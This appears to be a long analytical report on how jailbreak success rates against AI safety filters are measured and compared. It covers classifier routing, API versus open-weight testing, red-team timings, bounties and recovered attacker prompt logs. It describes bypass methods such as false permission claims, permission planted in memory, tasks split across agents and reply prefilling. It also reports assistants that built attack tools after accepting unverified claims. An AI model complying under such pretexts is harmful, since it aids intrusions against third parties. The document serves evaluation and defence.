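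Many of the ready-made safety filters performed poorly. Most of them did worse on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible innocent purpose, than on a broader set that included milder requests. The best filter was an ordinary 9-billion-parameter model prompted with instructions and a few examples. It lowered the attack success rate on ClearHarm to 0% and outperformed a filter that Google had built by giving the same model specialised training.

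The test conditions favoured the defence. McKenzie and colleagues set every system to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. It is 300 times the 0.05% that Anthropic reports on its own traffic, although the two rates come from different sets of requests. A filter this strict would drive away most customers. The three attacks were also not designed to get past filters. An attack that the team did design for this kind of system succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, or 33% when they developed it without access to the system itself.

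A 0% success rate for attacks designed for unfiltered models is weak evidence that a filter will stop attackers who know it is there. Sharma and colleagues told their participants how the system worked, so their exercise was a harder test in this respect.

### Filters on the strongest current models

Anthropic relies heavily on filters for its most capable models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, as are the 5.1 versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The filters are most of what keeps the general public from using Mythos's abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

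When a filter flags a request to Fable, Anthropic currently sends it to a weaker model chosen by subject: Claude Opus 5 for biology, chemistry and frontier AI development, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Neither model answers attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning. The weaker models have their own safeguards, so they may also block a flagged request. API customers have to turn this routing on, or flagged requests are blocked without being passed to another model.

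Routing makes a false alarm less costly, which allows a stricter filter. Suppose a filter estimates that a request is harmful with probability $p$. Blocking it is worthwhile if the expected harm of letting it through exceeds the expected cost of a wrongful block, or

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of blocking a harmless request and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of answering a harmful one. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the filter should block anything with a probability above about 1%. If a slightly worse answer from another model is only a tenth as bad as a refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

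Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because an attack that shifts the filter's decision only slightly will reach harmless material in the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. This argument works for narrow jailbreaks, but the margin does not protect against a universal one.

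The margin was very wide when Fable 5 launched in June 2026. In the first days, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the weaker model, though this soon changed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for the 2026 classifiers, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's filters cover far more subjects.

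Anthropic has since both tightened and loosened its filters. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the method gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming, and restored access on 1 July.

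In August, Anthropic rewrote the list of allowed and blocked biology content and retrained that filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biological questions. Anthropic still does not recommend Fable for professional biology, because the filter continues to block much of virology, toxicology and drug design. For Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, citing the model's greater capability, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

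To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters block before the model writes anything. The charge applies to requests blocked for biology, frontier AI development and attempts to copy the model's abilities, but not for cybersecurity. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, 50 blocked conversations of 20,000 tokens each would cost $8, which is unlikely to deter anyone. An automated search with 200,000 attempts of that length would cost $32,000, so the policy mainly affects large-scale attacks.

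According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first filter determines only whether a conversation is about biology. A second filter, which uses more compute, then examines the conversations that are. Detecting a topic is easier than detecting a jailbreak, but the first filter also sends harmless conversations about biology, such as homework questions, to the second stage.

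On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. More capable models need better filters because each attack that gets through can do more harm.

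## Comparing success rates across access settings

In Anthropic's jailbreak tests on chemical weapons topics, filters lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 86% to 4.4% with no change to the model's safety training. Anyone comparing two published rates therefore needs to know what else was running alongside the model when researchers measured them.

Suppose three tests each give an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%. The first uses downloaded weights, so anyone can repeat it on the same model years later. The second goes through an API, so its result reflects both the model and any other systems the provider was running that week. The third uses a finished chatbot, so its result also reflects the developer's instructions to the model and account checks. The downloaded model may well be the easiest to misuse, because an attacker can also modify its weights, and the 20% only measures attacks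 made by sending messages.

### What an API score measures

Two studies from May 2026 interpret API results in opposite ways. Conley and Chang write that Cisco's survey of 15 API models measures "base-model behavior" rather than the behavior of products that add system prompts, content filters or other custom software. Zhang and colleagues call the success rates in MT-JailBench "system-level measurements" because results for proprietary models may reflect the provider's safeguards as well as the model.

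The second reading is safer, because adding no filters does not remove the provider's. Zhang and colleagues mention safety classifiers and reasoning monitoring on GPT-5, and prompt filtering on Gemini 3 Pro, which Cisco also tested. Their third example, Anthropic's Petri, is a framework for evaluating models, so it would not block a request.

This uncertainty affects some large differences. With the smaller budget and all three judges, Crescendo succeeded on 63.5% of goals on Llama-3-70B and 18.3% on GPT-5. The 45-point gap could be due entirely to better safety training or in large part to GPT-5's classifiers.

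High API rates are easier to interpret than low ones. If the same messages go to a model with and without filters, an attack can succeed against the filtered system only if the model complies and the filters also let the answer through. Hence

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{system}} \le \text{ASR}_{\text{model}}$$

Gemini 3 Pro's multi-turn attack success rate was 73.35% in Cisco's survey, so the model without any API filters was probably at least that vulnerable to those attacks. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.16% could mean that the model rarely complies, or that it often complies but has good filters around it. For adaptive attacks, the API rate is only an approximate lower bound on the model's own rate, because a block changes what the attacker sends next. The bound also doesn't account for hidden instructions, which can make a model more or less willing to answer.

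API results also go out of date without warning. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, so identical prompts sent in July and September would have been screened by different filters under the same model name. Researchers could detect some of these changes by sending a small fixed set of prompts at the start and end of a study.

Downloaded weights are more stable, but tests of "the same model" can still use different versions of it. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, it ran a compressed version because the developer, Z.ai, appeared to serve that version to its own users. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check that compression and configuration had not damaged the model (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

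### Counting blocked requests, errors and suspended accounts

An attempt on an API can fail in ways that have no equivalent on a downloaded model. Take an invented test with 1,000 planned attempts:

- 120 succeed.
- The model refuses or gives a harmless answer in 480.
- A filter blocks 250.
- 50 end in a technical error.
- The tester never sends the last 100, because the provider suspends the account.

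The ASR depends on which of these the tester counts.

| Attempts left out of the total | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120/1,000 | 12.0% |
| Unsent | 120/900 | 13.3% |
| Unsent and errors | 120/850 | 14.1% |
| Unsent, errors and filter blocks | 120/600 | 20.0% |

The 14.1% is the best estimate of how often an attempt gets through a working system. The 20% understates how often attempts would succeed without the filters, because it leaves out blocked attempts and an output filter mostly removes harmful answers. If 200 of the 250 blocked attempts would have succeeded without the filter, the model's own rate would be 320/850, or 37.6%. Measuring this rate directly requires a test with the filters switched off.

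In Cisco's data, Conley and Chang label each attempt as a success for the attacker or for the defence, so a refusal by the model would look the same as a block by a provider's filter.

Testers should normally retry technical errors. If that isn't possible, they can report the ASR as a range. For the 900 attempts sent, the ASR would be 13.3% if all 50 errors had been failures and 18.9% if all had been successes. If one particular message always returns an error and others don't, the error may be an unlabelled filter block.

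A suspension is harder to express as a percentage. In the invented test, the provider suspended the account after 900 attempts. A real attacker with one account would have had to stop there, but a tester who opens another account and finishes the remaining 100 may report an ASR that does not show the suspension. Reporting the number of accounts used and the number of attempts before each suspension would preserve this information. If a provider exempts approved testers from suspension, their results reflect attacks by someone the provider would normally have banned.

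Refusals can prevent a test from producing a score. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Although the refusals left the benchmark without a capability score, they are a strong result for the model's safeguards, so leaving the model out of a table of attack success rates would remove one of the best performers.

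CAISI avoided the problem in its tests of exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It counted the messages a model completed, up to 300, before the model or its safeguards stopped the work. This method produces a usable score even when a block comes early, but the score still combines the model's refusals with blocks by filters.

In multi-turn tests, the ASR can also depend on what the tester does after a message is blocked. The tester may end the conversation, continue with the blocked message still in the history, or go back and replace it. An API usually permits all three, but a chat product may not, so an ASR measured on one may not apply to the other even if their filters are identical.

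### The added powers of a weight holder

An open-weight model can be misused even if it resists multi-turn jailbreaks, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain it to stop refusing or control how its reply begins. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that an attack controlling the start of the reply succeeded 99.6% of the time in FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

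CAISI calls its results from prompting alone a "lower bound" for open-weight models. If one such model has a multi-turn ASR of 5% and another has 60%, the lower rate may stop a casual user, and the difference matters to a company building a chatbot on one of them, but it matters little to someone who can retrain the model. That person is limited mainly by the model's knowledge and capabilities and by the cost of running it.

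User verification has a similar limit. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Z.ai planned to strengthen the safeguards of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights and to offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users. Z.ai can enforce such a rule on its own servers. On a downloaded copy, the restriction would have to be built into the model, and anyone with the copy could try to remove it with further training.

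### US government comparisons

CAISI has compared several Chinese open-weight models with US models, though not always on jailbreaks. Its first comparison, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and the US models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

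The models in the two groups were not all tested in the same access setting. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' APIs, which is possible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss but not for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. The 86-point gap may therefore include the effect of provider safeguards on some of the US models.

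A separate result for gpt-oss would help show how much of the gap is due to provider filters, because a self-hosted copy has none. TechRepublic reports success rates of 5% to 12% for the US models. If that range includes a self-hosted gpt-oss, provider filters cannot explain its low rate, and safety training would be the most likely reason.

The GLM-5.2 assessment describes its access settings more clearly. CAISI reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs and ran the Chinese models on its own servers. For the safeguard tests, the US models had the system-level protections that the public gets, including specialised classifiers where the developer used them. The Chinese models had no added filters, as would normally be the case when a person or company runs them locally.

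This is a reasonable way to compare what people can get from each model, but it can't show which developer's safety training works better. CAISI also warns that results through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own API might differ, especially in tests of safeguards and security.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten exploit-development tasks that were not framed as openly malicious. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

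This is compatible with SaferAI's finding, reported by The Next Web, that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. A model can reliably refuse requests that state a harmful purpose and still help with similar work when the purpose is unstated. An ASR based only on openly malicious requests would not measure that weakness.

With 30 requests, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 18 percentage points, so the cyber test can separate only models that behave very differently. More importantly, these comparisons provide little direct evidence about Crescendo-style conversations, in which an attacker gradually escalates. All 30 requests were single messages, and although the exploit tasks ran over many steps, the model was carrying out work rather than responding to an attacker.

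Some of CAISI's other reports have no bearing on jailbreak resistance. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for ability and political censorship, and DeepSeek V4 Pro for ability and cost. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested closed US models with their system-level safeguards off to measure their full ability. The US scores therefore describe what the models can do without those safeguards, not what a member of the public could get from them. The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the offensive tasks.

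In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against "safeguarded Claude models". The Claude result includes the effect of any protections Anthropic had added, so the test is better evidence about the two systems than about the models' training. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

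The US government also has an interest in how American models compare. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary presented them as evidence that American AI dominates. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. This is a good reason to want the settings and the results for individual models published in full, though it doesn't make the measured rates wrong.

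### DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its own API

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the developer's official API, the setting that CAISI had left out. Struppek and colleagues sent requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The system blocked every direct request, but under attack it complied between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain.

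One of the three attacks was a jailbreak posted publicly for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It succeeded every time on V4-Pro without any changes. A high transfer rate is least surprising between two versions from the same developer. Still, neither the new model's training nor any safeguards DeepSeek was running on its servers stopped an attack that was already public.

Rates this high mean, by the inequality above, that the model itself must have complied at least 98% of the time and that any filters must have let nearly all of the harmful answers through. A low rate on the same API would have been much harder to interpret, because the model, the filters or both could have been responsible.

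Struppek and colleagues do not give the number of requests or describe how they judged success. If 99.6% is simply the share of attempts that succeeded, there were at least a couple of hundred attempts, so chance is unlikely to matter much. A lenient judge could have inflated the rates, but the team also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding. That ability is considerable, since CAISI (2026) found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, or roughly eight months behind the leading US models.

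Two of the three attacks needed controls that an API may offer but an ordinary chat product does not. The third, a public jailbreak, needed only the user's message, so a product built on the model would also be exposed to it unless the product's maker had added protection.

API access lets a provider add filters, block known attacks and close accounts, but it offers no protection unless the provider does these things. FAR.AI's later comparison of four API models supports this, since the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 for one model to more than $14,000 for the two strongest.

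Cost has an advantage over ASR here because it includes the search budget. But it depends on the attacker's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that a skilled attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. For an open-weight model, a comparable figure would also have to account for the cost of retraining, which could be cheaper than searching for a jailbreak.

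### Separating the filter from failed transfer

An attack that works on a downloaded model may fail on an API because it does not suit the new model, because a filter stops it, or for some other reason. Testing the same target with and without filters, using both replayed and adapted attacks, can separate the first two explanations.

In this invented example, researchers start with 200 harmful goals and, for each goal, one attack that worked on a downloaded model. The target is a different model, whose provider has agreed to switch off its filters for half of the tests. The researchers first replay every attack unchanged. They then let the attacker revise each one, with up to 20 attempts per goal, against the same configuration they are scoring.

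| Target configuration | Replayed attacks, success by goal | Adapted attacks, success by goal |
|---|---|---|
| Filters off | 40% | 85% |
| Filters on | 4% | 15% |

The difference between the rows measures the effect of the filters, which is 36 percentage points for replayed attacks and 70 for adapted ones. The difference between the columns measures failed transfer, meaning goals that an attacker can reach on the target but not with the original attack. That is 45 points with the filters off and 11 with them on. If $S$ is the success rate, then

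$$\text{filter effect} = S_{\text{off}} - S_{\text{on}}$$

$$\text{failed transfer} = S_{\text{adapted}} - S_{\text{replayed}}$$

where the first formula compares the same kind of attack and the second compares the same filter setting.

A study that measured only the source model and the filtered API would find that the success rate drops from 100% to 4%, but it could not show how much of that drop the filters caused. The filters account for only 36 of the 96 points. Another 45 come from failed transfer, and the remaining 15 are goals on which attacks against the target failed even when the attacker could adapt and there were no filters.

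The split depends on the order of the steps. Starting with adapted attacks gives 15 points for the target's own resistance, 70 for the filters and 11 for failed transfer. More attacks get past the model in this order, so the filters have more to stop. They stop a slightly smaller share of the adapted attacks that would otherwise succeed, 82% compared with 90% for replayed ones. A single "filter effect" wouldn't show this difference, so researchers should publish all four rates.

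The two columns also differ in the number of attempts. Some of the 85% may come from having 20 tries instead of one, not from adapting to the target. Sending each original attack 20 times would show how much the extra tries contribute.

A further test could take the attacks adapted with the filters off and run them unchanged with the filters on. This would measure how the filters handle an attacker who doesn't know about them, which is close to what McKenzie and colleagues measured when their best filter reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

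Outsiders can run the whole design on an open-weight model with filters they have built themselves, but they need the provider's help to run it on a commercial model. CAISI had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with and without system-level safeguards, but used the versions without safeguards only to measure ability. Running its jailbreak tests on both versions of each model would have shown how much of the gap with GLM-5.2 came from the safeguards around the US models.

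### What to report with a success rate

For an ASR to be comparable with another, researchers need to state:

- the exact model version, the dates of testing, and who hosted it;
- which filters, hidden instructions and routing were active, and which of these the researchers could not check;
- what the attacker could control, including the system instructions, the conversation history and the start of the reply;
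- whether they replayed attacks from another model or adapted them to the target, and with what search budget;
- whether the rate is per attempt, conversation or goal, and who or what judged success;
- separate counts of successes, refusals, filter blocks, replies from another model, errors and unsent attempts, along with any account suspensions;
- for an open-weight model, whether they tested retraining or only messages.

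For the filtered target in the invented example, that might read: "From 7 to 11 September, we tested the model through its provider's API with default filters and no system instructions of our own. Attacks adapted over at most 20 attempts succeeded on 30 of 200 goals (15%), as judged by two people. The filters blocked 2,100 of 3,400 attempts, and the provider suspended three accounts. We could not check whether the provider changed the filters during the test."

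## Red-team programmes and records of real misuse

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how many goals an attacker reaches within a fixed budget. Expert red teams often set themselves one demanding goal instead, usually a universal jailbreak, and record how long it takes. Logs recovered from real attackers record what people do when no researcher has chosen their task or method, but they don't provide either measure.

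### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

An expert took 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one model, using an attack that was already public. Doing the same with a model released six months later took over seven hours and a new attack. Davies gives two similar comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work.

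| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio | Chance of such a ratio by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 7 hours | 42 | 2.3% |
| One model, on other harmful topics and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 | 3.2% |
| Recent models from two providers, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 | 9.1% |

The last column is a rough check on how much these figures can bear, since a single search may simply be lucky. Suppose each time comes from one search, and the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every minute. If two models are equally hard to attack, the second search will take at least $r$ times as long as the first with probability

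$$P(T_2 \ge r\,T_1) = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

By this measure, the gap between the two providers could be luck, but the other two gaps probably aren't. Real searches are less random than the formula assumes. For example, the team broke the first model in the table with an attack they already knew, and a second try would presumably have been just as quick.

Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". It counts only the time the team spends on a new model, not the two years of experience and accumulated methods the team brings to it. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Because the team also improves between tests, the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours may understate how much the safeguards improved.

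AISI attributes the improvement mainly to companies' efforts on defences, not to models becoming more capable. Part of its evidence comes from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan AI, which develops red-teaming tools, where people attacked many models used as agents. AISI compared each model's resistance to a selection of these attacks with its score on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies describes the trend as positive but small beside the 40-fold change in the first row of the table.

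The competition and the timed tests complement each other. A competition tests many models against many people's ideas, but it measures the success rate of a chosen set of attacks, and a different set could change how the models rank. The timed tests follow one skilled team until its search ends, but they cover far fewer systems.

### Why a defender wants to know the hours

Time to jailbreak is useful to a provider because the provider can respond. Suppose an attacker needs $T$ hours to find a working jailbreak, uses it until the provider fixes it $D$ hours later, and then starts searching again. The share of the time in which the attacker has a working jailbreak is

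$$\frac{D}{D+T}$$

| Time to find each jailbreak | Provider fixes it after 1 hour | Provider fixes it after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 86% | 99% |
| 7 hours | 13% | 77% |
| 100 hours | 1% | 19% |

Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle if the provider notices and responds within an hour, but a modest one if it takes a day. An ASR cannot support this comparison because it does not measure how soon the next attack will arrive. On a downloaded model $D$ is unlimited, so after the first success the attacker has a permanently working jailbreak, however long it took to find. AISI's times for open-weight models were also very short.

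The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed set of single-prompt attacks on the bare model, without the filters used in production. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks. Yet when FAR.AI tested the complete system, the same model resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak that cost less than an estimated $14,000.

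GPT-6 Astra withstood 97.3% of the same biology attacks. OpenAI's attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the comparison favours Astra. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that had no role in Astra's training. It also ran a multi-turn test with adaptive attackers, in which a model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it withstands all $n$. Astra again did better than its predecessors on this test, which is closer to what a defender needs to know.

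### Company programmes and bounties

AISI has since concentrated on cybersecurity. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

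AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which worked to reproduce and fix each one before launch. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and these jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. AISI still expected further testing to find similar attacks.

These hours are hard to compare with FAR.AI's $14,000 for the same model. AISI's testers could read the safety-filter model's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and its decision on each attempt, none of which ordinary users see. Someone without that access would probably have needed longer, though nobody has published how much.

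Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch. Four such organisations later found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's internal testers did find new techniques that got the model to help write exploits, and the company then addressed them. These testers had access to Astra's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which may explain the difference. One group's failure to find jailbreaks is therefore only limited evidence that none exist.

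OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made changes. The zero result covers one attack that OpenAI already knew about and had prepared for.

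OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, it argues, the effort required grows exponentially. This holds if one block ends the whole task. With a 90% chance of getting through each turn, an attacker would complete 100 turns without a block about 0.003% of the time. But if the attacker can retry a blocked turn, the same task takes about 111 messages on average, which is a weak deterrent. The argument therefore depends on blocks having consequences, such as a restricted or closed account.

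Bounties bring in more people and let defenders learn about attacks that are already circulating, but the hours spent on them need careful interpretation. Participants in Anthropic's bounty for attacks on its prototype Constitutional Classifiers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without producing a full universal jailbreak. If successes arrive at a steady rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $H$ hours is $e^{-\lambda H}$. A rate above one per 1,000 hours would produce no successes in 3,000 hours less than 5% of the time, so the true rate for those participants was probably lower.

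At one success per 1,000 hours, a team would have a 0.7% chance of succeeding within seven hours. AISI's experts have succeeded on several systems in about seven hours or less. The systems and standards of success differed, but so did the people, and a specialist can clearly do more in an hour than an average volunteer. A programme that reports total hours should also report how they were divided among participants and how experienced those participants were.

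### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on the records of hackers who acted for their own reasons, unlike red-teamers, who are asked to attack. Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, collected the prompt logs and other files that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on a user's computer. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed these files online.

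Talos found that people most often claimed to have permission. They told the model that they owned the target, or that the work was part of a hacking contest or a bug bounty, and in many cases they did not have to give proof. Some stored a general claim of permission in the assistant's memory, so it carried over to later sessions. Others split a project across sessions and files. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

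Larsen, in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, reports that Google's threat researchers found attackers using the same sort of pretext, posing as students in a hacking contest.

Talos gives figures for individual cases but no total number of logs or people.

| Case | Record | How the safeguards fared |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for flooding websites with traffic | Conversation with a novice who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs | The model objected repeatedly, but only after building a basic version |
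| Bulk email to doubtful address lists | Five sessions | The model called the plan close to phishing, then accepted an unsupported claim about the recipients |
| Security testing of Brazilian websites | 64 sessions, over 500 commands | Some refusals held; in other sessions a claim of ownership was enough |
| Access to paid AI and live camera services | Two sessions, over 4,200 tool actions | The model did work that the operator called a contest |
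| Attacks on Telegram apps | An agent's instructions, conversations and reports | The model resisted, and the operator switched to an uncensored one |

In the first case, the refusals came too late, so scoring only the final reply would miss a real successful attack. The last case shows that API safeguards cannot stop someone who can do the same work with another model.

Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection, but its own cases are more mixed. In several, the model demanded written authorisation or refused to run an exploit against a live website. Some of the users were probably legitimate. One user's instructions matched a real bug-bounty programme and listed which systems were off limits, and the work produced more than 40 documented findings. Helping this user was not a guardrail failure. Cisco's commercial interest in protection outside the model is relevant here too.

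### Splitting and persistence

A filter that reads the conversation history $H_{t-1}$ can track gradual escalation, but it can't track a task split across sessions, because each new session starts with an empty history. If someone asks the cooking assistant for one part of a secret recipe in each of four sessions, the filter processes only one part at a time.

The most developed example in the logs was Hephaestus, a toolkit whose operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that any model objected, and reported a series of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia.

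The natural defence against split tasks is to connect sessions from the same account. OpenAI says it improved how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations, but it gives no measure of how well this works against such tasks. This defence cannot cover requests sent to another company or to a downloaded model.

*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) puts task splitting first, while Talos describes ownership claims as one of the most common methods. Without counts, we cannot tell which method was used more often or which worked more often.

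Persistence is easier to document. The novice in the first case kept arguing long after the model began to object. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes a separate set of logs from an intrusion into Mexican government bodies, in which the attackers repeatedly revised their prompts to Claude and attempted jailbreaks. This resembles the iterative refinement of laboratory attacks, except that a person revised the prompts. The campaign collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data.

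### Why logs cannot give a success rate

Researchers can't calculate a success rate from recovered logs because the logs don't show the total number of attempts. People who get what they want keep using the tool and leave long records, while people who meet a refusal may give up and leave almost nothing.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a coding assistant. The model refuses 900 of them, who leave after one session each. The other 100 get help and have 50 sessions each, so they account for 5,000 of the 5,900 sessions, or 85%. A researcher who sampled these sessions at random would conclude that the safeguards hardly worked, although they stopped 90% of the people.

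The sample is also limited to people who left their files exposed. They were probably less careful than average, and more careful attackers may use more elaborate methods. Axios notes that the hackers mostly used closed models, but this may partly reflect where Talos looked, since the tools it names mainly connect to such models. An attack developed privately on a downloaded model would appear in these logs only in its finished form, if at all.

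Providers are better placed to calculate a rate because they have records of both refused and successful requests. They would still have to decide which requests were malicious, and judging by the logs, that is difficult in cybersecurity.

### Laboratory attacks and real ones

Both the laboratory studies and the logs show that persistence helps attackers and that a series of harmless-looking requests can add up to something harmful. The techniques differ, however. Much of the research literature concerns optimised attacks, such as meaningless suffixes or prompts refined by another model, but Talos found no such attacks.

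One likely reason is the choice of tasks. Benchmarks such as HarmBench use openly harmful requests, which a safety-trained model will usually refuse unless the attacker disguises them. Much of the work the hackers wanted was ordinary security work except for its target. CAISI saw the same contrast in how GLM-5.2 handled openly malicious and neutrally worded requests. An attacker who can get help just by claiming to have permission has no reason to learn a harder technique.

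Making the model more resistant to jailbreaks would not solve this, because the model may be right to answer if the user's claim is true. OpenAI's approach is to verify users instead of relying on their claims. Under its default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under an access programme for vetted defenders.

The logs are much less informative about biological or chemical weapons. Harmless uses are rarer in these areas, so a filter can be stricter, and AISI's experts generally needed much longer to break safeguards on biological misuse than on other topics. OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.6 likewise caught 94.8% of high-risk examples in a difficult biology test, compared with 80.6% in the equivalent cyber test. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon may well need elaborate methods that hackers did not need.

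Attacks also sometimes failed even when the model complied. In the Brazilian case, the model helped run about 1.9 million password guesses without a successful login, and in the camera case its attempt to take over a server failed. Talos found that the outcome depended largely on the user's skill. Novices got tools that they could not repair or improve, while experienced operators built far more capable ones. A laboratory judge would probably have given many of these replies the same score for both groups.
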